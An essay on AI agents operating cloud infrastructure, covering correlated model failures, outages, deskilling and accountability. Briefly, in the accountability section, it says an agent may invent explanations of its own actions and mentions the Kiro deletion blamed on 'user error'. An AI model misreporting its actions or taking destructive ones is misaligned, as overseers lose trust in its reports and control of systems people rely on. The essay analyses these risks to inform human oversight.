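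Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a sharp rise in bug reports at QEMU from about March 2026, when models seem to have become much better at finding security flaws. One person filed 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words. At 200 words a minute, a report of that length takes about 20 minutes to read, and 120 of them would take about 40 hours.

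Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential reports concern neglected parts of the code that few people run in production, so these reports are unlikely to get any attention. Sorting them still takes time away from the parts that cloud providers use. AI-generated reports can therefore harm a project's reliability even if the project bans AI-generated code.

These accounts come from a few people who chose to write about the problem, and maintainers with no complaints have less reason to write. Surveys reach more people but also have weaknesses. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's large annual developer survey is not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. Stack Overflow also reworded its main question about AI in 2026, so a change in the answers from 2025 may partly reflect the new wording.

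### Why others delegate

Some of the engineers who describe these problems also use AI to deal with them. Bennée reports that QEMU's developers are trying out language models to do the initial sorting of bug reports and send each one to the right person. A wrong guess does little harm, because a developer still has to assess the bug and decide what to do. Bennée also expects the surge in bug reports to subside, as it did after earlier tools such as fuzzers uncovered many old faults, and hopes that it will leave the software more reliable.

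Bennée asks people who find bugs with automated tools to propose a patch too, since a patch is often clearer than a long description. But under QEMU's ban on AI-written code, they would have to write the patch themselves. Bonzini's proposal would let AI write it if it was short, which fits Bennée's request much better.

Bonzini wants AI for tedious work after a person has decided how it should be done. For example, the interface of a new Linux kernel feature keeps changing during review, and someone has to keep adjusting the QEMU code that uses it. Tsirkin values AI for improving the English of contributors who are not native speakers. Even Nelson approves of some uses, such as translating messages and finding places where Rust's error messages would confuse a beginner.

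Whether a project can accept AI-written code also depends on who would be liable for it. Red Hat, a large Linux company, judged the legal risk acceptable, but Bonzini notes that a community of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing. Even an unfounded claim could distract volunteers for a long time. Two groups can therefore agree on the code's quality but adopt opposite rules.

Waiting for human review does more harm during an outage than in routine software maintenance. If a patch to QEMU waits a month for a reviewer, users can keep running the old version. During an outage, users have no working version, and every minute an engineer spends reading a proposed repair adds to the downtime. This helps explain why Google lets its AI Operator handle minor incidents alone, while volunteers who maintain the underlying software ask contributors to slow down.

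## Arguments for keeping AI out that do not rest on error rates

An AI that made fewer mistakes than engineers could still be a poor choice for core systems. Operators that use the same model may all fail at once, and an AI that repairs a cloud may go down with it. Engineers may lose the skills they need when the AI is unavailable, and it can be unclear who is responsible for what an agent did. Some of these arguments apply equally to ordinary automation, and some are better reasons for keeping backups or having engineers practice than for a ban.

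### Operators that fail together

Suppose ten cloud providers each have a 1% chance a year of a severe AI-caused failure. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year (10 × 0.01), whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared model. The rest of the picture changes completely:

| | Independent failures | Fully linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
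| Chance of a year without any failure | 90.4% | 99% |
| Chance that all ten fail in the same year | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

Linked failures make bad years rarer but much worse. Whether this is worse overall depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If ten failures do ten times the harm of one, linking them does not change the expected harm. If harm grows with the square of the number, so that ten failures do 100 times the harm of one, the expected harm is about nine times as high when failures are linked (1.0 compared with 0.109). Harm from cloud failures plausibly grows in something like this way, because customers of one failed provider can move some of their work to the other nine, but have nowhere to move it if all ten fail.

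Real providers would fall somewhere between the two columns. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a mathematical study with illustrative numbers, separates faults confined to one agent from faults in a model that many agents share. Spare agents protect only against the first kind. Suppose 0.9 percentage points of each provider's 1% annual risk of failure come from its own faults and 0.1 points from the shared model. A customer that spreads its work over three providers and needs only one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing all three in a year to their separate faults (0.009³). It still has a 0.1% chance of losing them all to a fault in the shared model, and adding a fourth provider that uses the same model would not lower that chance.

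*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which concerns British financial firms, points out that a single firm cannot see a shared dependency from its own position or remove it with its own controls. For example, a bank might choose two cloud providers for safety without knowing that both use the same model to repair their networks.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Operators could use different models, but this helps only to the extent that those models fail differently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, such pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models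 agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can be useless. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. People would probably agree on many wrong answers too, because a question often has one wrong answer that is especially tempting.

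Tests of code are closer to infrastructure work. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The figure fell to 24% when one model wrote all five. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is discouraging for infrastructure, where some of the largest outages arise from unusual conditions.

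It is unclear whether better models will help. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and most of the models in both are now old.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. This time coding agents wrote it, and the 48 versions that passed an entry test were run on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

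Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake. They needed to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but found the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than necessary. Switching to another company's agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent product failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different products.

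Even so, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs for a single version to 131 for groups of three. A mix of models is therefore worth using, but an operator cannot multiply their failure rates to get a combined rate, because their failures are not independent.

In 1986, human programmers also failed together more often than chance predicts, so shared misunderstanding is not unique to AI. The argument would count specifically against AI only with evidence that agents at ten companies share more mistakes than engineers at ten companies do. Kim and colleagues cite a comparison in which models' responses resembled one another more than people's did, but it used creative tasks, which are a poor guide to network repair.

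The argument also holds only if a trigger reaches every operator at about the same time. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single species raises the risk of losing the whole crop. They mainly discuss decisions about people, but the caution applies here too. Operators can install model updates on different days so that a bad update doesn't harm them all at once, much as AWS releases its own changes region by region. A shared model also has the advantage that its vendor can fix a fault for everyone after one operator finds it.

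Ordinary software can fail in the same way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI broadens the risk because the model that wrote a change may also be used to repair the damage. The misunderstanding that caused the outage could then also mislead the agent investigating it.

### Repairing a cloud from inside it

An agent that repairs a cloud needs computers, a network and a way to log in. If it gets these from the cloud it is repairing, it may be unavailable when engineers need it.

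Facebook's engineers fell into a trap of this kind on 4 October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), a maintenance command meant to measure spare capacity on the network between its data centres disconnected all the data centres. A bug in the program that should have blocked the command let it through. Facebook's DNS servers were programmed to treat losing contact with the data centres as a sign of a faulty connection, so they withdrew the internet routes to themselves. The rest of the internet could then no longer look up Facebook's addresses.

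Facebook's engineers could not connect to the data centres remotely because the normal network and the separate emergency network were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools had stopped working without DNS. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. An AI agent on Facebook's network would also have lost access, and it could not have gone to the buildings to make repairs.

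AI services have failed because of faults in the clouds they run on. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident on 23 July 2026, when an infrastructure provider's maintenance system extended a routine job to the wrong network devices and removed routes that carried traffic. Over a period of six hours and 42 minutes, some users got errors from ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, and the interface that other companies' programs use to reach OpenAI's models. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic protection against attacks began dropping traffic, which caused a second wave of errors. Another customer of that provider who had planned to use Codex to work around the network fault could have found Codex unavailable because of the same fault.

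Having several AI suppliers may not solve this, because they can have trouble at the same time, as three did on 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) collect the providers' accounts. SpaceXAI is the company some reports still call xAI.

| Service | Trouble, Pacific time | Provider's explanation |
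|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 6:25 to 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 to about 10:00 am | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 to 8:17 am, then a second period of errors | A routing error in the first period |

All three had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates rather than a complete loss of service, so an operator with contracts for all three might still have got some requests through. OpenAI also warned that, to recover, some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones with it again, which would be an extra step for an engineer in the middle of an outage.

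The Claude and Grok failures may have had a common cause. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the Colossus sites. SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" after the Memphis outage, but neither it nor Anthropic has confirmed that the outage affected Claude. No public evidence connects OpenAI's routing error to Memphis. People who turned to ChatGPT when Claude failed may have added to its load, though OpenAI did not give this as a cause.

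Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that outages of these services are common but that it is unusual for all three to happen at once. If each service had three hours of trouble a month at independent times, all three would overlap for only about two seconds a year on average. Outages may cluster in working hours, when use is heavy and engineers make changes, which would make an overlap more likely. The simultaneous outage is still a reason to ask AI suppliers where their models run, because a single power cut could stop two companies' models if both run in the same building.

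The best reply to the whole argument is that Facebook's lockout involved ordinary tools, and the remedy is the same for AI. An operator needs a way to repair its systems that does not depend on those systems, such as a small model on separate machines, printed procedures, or engineers with keys to the building. Facebook also says it was helped by drills in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills had taught its engineers to restore services gradually, to avoid a surge that would have crashed them again, although Facebook had never rehearsed losing its whole network.

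Circular dependence is therefore a good reason not to rely on AI alone. An agent that shortens most outages still helps even if it is unavailable during the worst ones, as long as engineers can manage those without it.

### The engineer who has to take over

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people could reliably monitor automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people with these remaining tasks. But people lose skills they don't use, and they cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. The failures left to them are also the hard ones, so operators need unusual skill despite having had little practice.

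Bainbridge adds that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by hand, but later generations would not have. The most reliable automation may therefore need the most spending on training. Better AI strengthens this argument, even though it weakens arguments based on error rates.

A recent experiment supports part of this argument. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave some of the engineers access to an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, the tested skill closest to repairing a live system. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The engineers without AI ran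 into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors helped them learn.

Engineers who mostly handed the work to the assistant averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the code averaged 65% or more. The engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway. The study also covered only a single short task, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it is weak evidence about an engineer's skill after a year of working with agents.

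People who rely on AI may also lose skills they already have, and the clearest evidence of this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop.

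If cloud engineers respond in the same way, the exclusion thesis would not preserve their skill at diagnosis, because all three of its versions allow AI to give advice that replaces the engineers' own diagnosis. Under the action ban, an engineer at a company like Kuaishou would still type the repair by hand, but would read the agent's diagnosis and gradually lose the ability to make one. This would also weaken the approval rule, because someone who can no longer diagnose a fault cannot properly judge a proposed repair.

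Banning AI advice would keep engineers in practice, but it would lose more time than necessary. An operator could instead ask engineers to diagnose some incidents themselves before they see the agent's answer. At Kuaishou the diagnostic system saved about 40 minutes per incident, so leaving one incident in five to people would add about eight minutes per incident on average, and would do less harm if those incidents were minor. Engineers could also replay old incidents on a copy of the system, which would cause no downtime, or train on the broken systems that researchers build to test agents. Bainbridge recommended simulators and regular manual work for the same reason, but warned that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults.

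Bainbridge was writing about conventional control systems, so the argument applies to ordinary automation. A fixed script takes over routine repairs but leaves the puzzling ones to people, who stay in practice at solving them. An AI agent can take over the puzzling repairs as well.

### Who answers for an agent

When a core system fails, its users can reasonably expect that somebody had the power to prevent it, can explain what happened and will bear the consequences. An AI agent cannot bear consequences, and it may invent its explanation. If it acted under an engineer's credentials, the engineer's name appears in the logs, even though the engineer may not have known what the agent was doing. By this argument, nobody should give an agent power over systems that millions of people need, however rarely it makes mistakes.

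Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. The problem is older than language models, and Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Amazon's description of the Kiro deletion as "user error" raises the same worry.

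An engineer can be recorded as having approved an AI's actions without having understood them. Someone who approves 100 actions in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, even with no other work to do.

However, organisations are already held responsible for things that none of their staff chose. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law can also hold a manager responsible for work that someone else did. In 2023 a British regulator fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration, because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly.

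An operator could treat an agent much like that supplier by naming in advance a senior person who decides what the agent may do and answers for the result. This is fairer than blaming whoever was logged in, since that person often cannot change the agent's permissions. The operator should also give each agent its own identity, as Amazon now does, and keep a record of the instruction, the agent's plan and any approval, so that an investigator does not have to rely on the agent's own account.

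When a fixed program does harm, engineers can usually find the rule that produced the action and correct it, as AWS set out to do with the programs that emptied DynamoDB's DNS record. When a language model does harm, they can see what it did but may never learn why, and can only restrict or replace it. A named manager can therefore vouch for what an agent is permitted to do, but not for the decisions it makes within those permissions.

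### Where a ban would help

| Argument | Does it count against ordinary automation? | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failure | Yes, though one model may do more kinds of work than one program | A mix of suppliers, staggered updates and some systems without AI |
| Circular dependence | Yes, equally | A repair route outside the cloud, and drills that use it |
| Loss of skill | Yes, though AI also takes over diagnosis | Regular practice without AI |
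| Accountability | Partly, since engineers can usually trace a fixed rule | Separate identities, good records and a named person, with a ban on actions nobody will answer for |

The risk of shared failure is the best argument for excluding AI, but it applies only to some operators. Suppose one of the ten linked providers in the example stops using AI and has an independent 1% chance of a severe failure each year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year drops from 1% to 0.01%. If running without AI made that provider five times as likely to fail, the chance of all ten failing would still be only 0.05%. But the expected number of failures across the ten would rise from 0.1 to 0.14 a year.

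A second provider without AI would add much less, because the first has already removed most of the risk of losing everything. A single company could apply the same reasoning by letting AI agents work on its main systems but keeping them away from its backups and emergency network. No single provider could take on all the work of the other nine, so the one without AI is useful only if it has room for the customers who most need to move, such as hospitals and emergency services.
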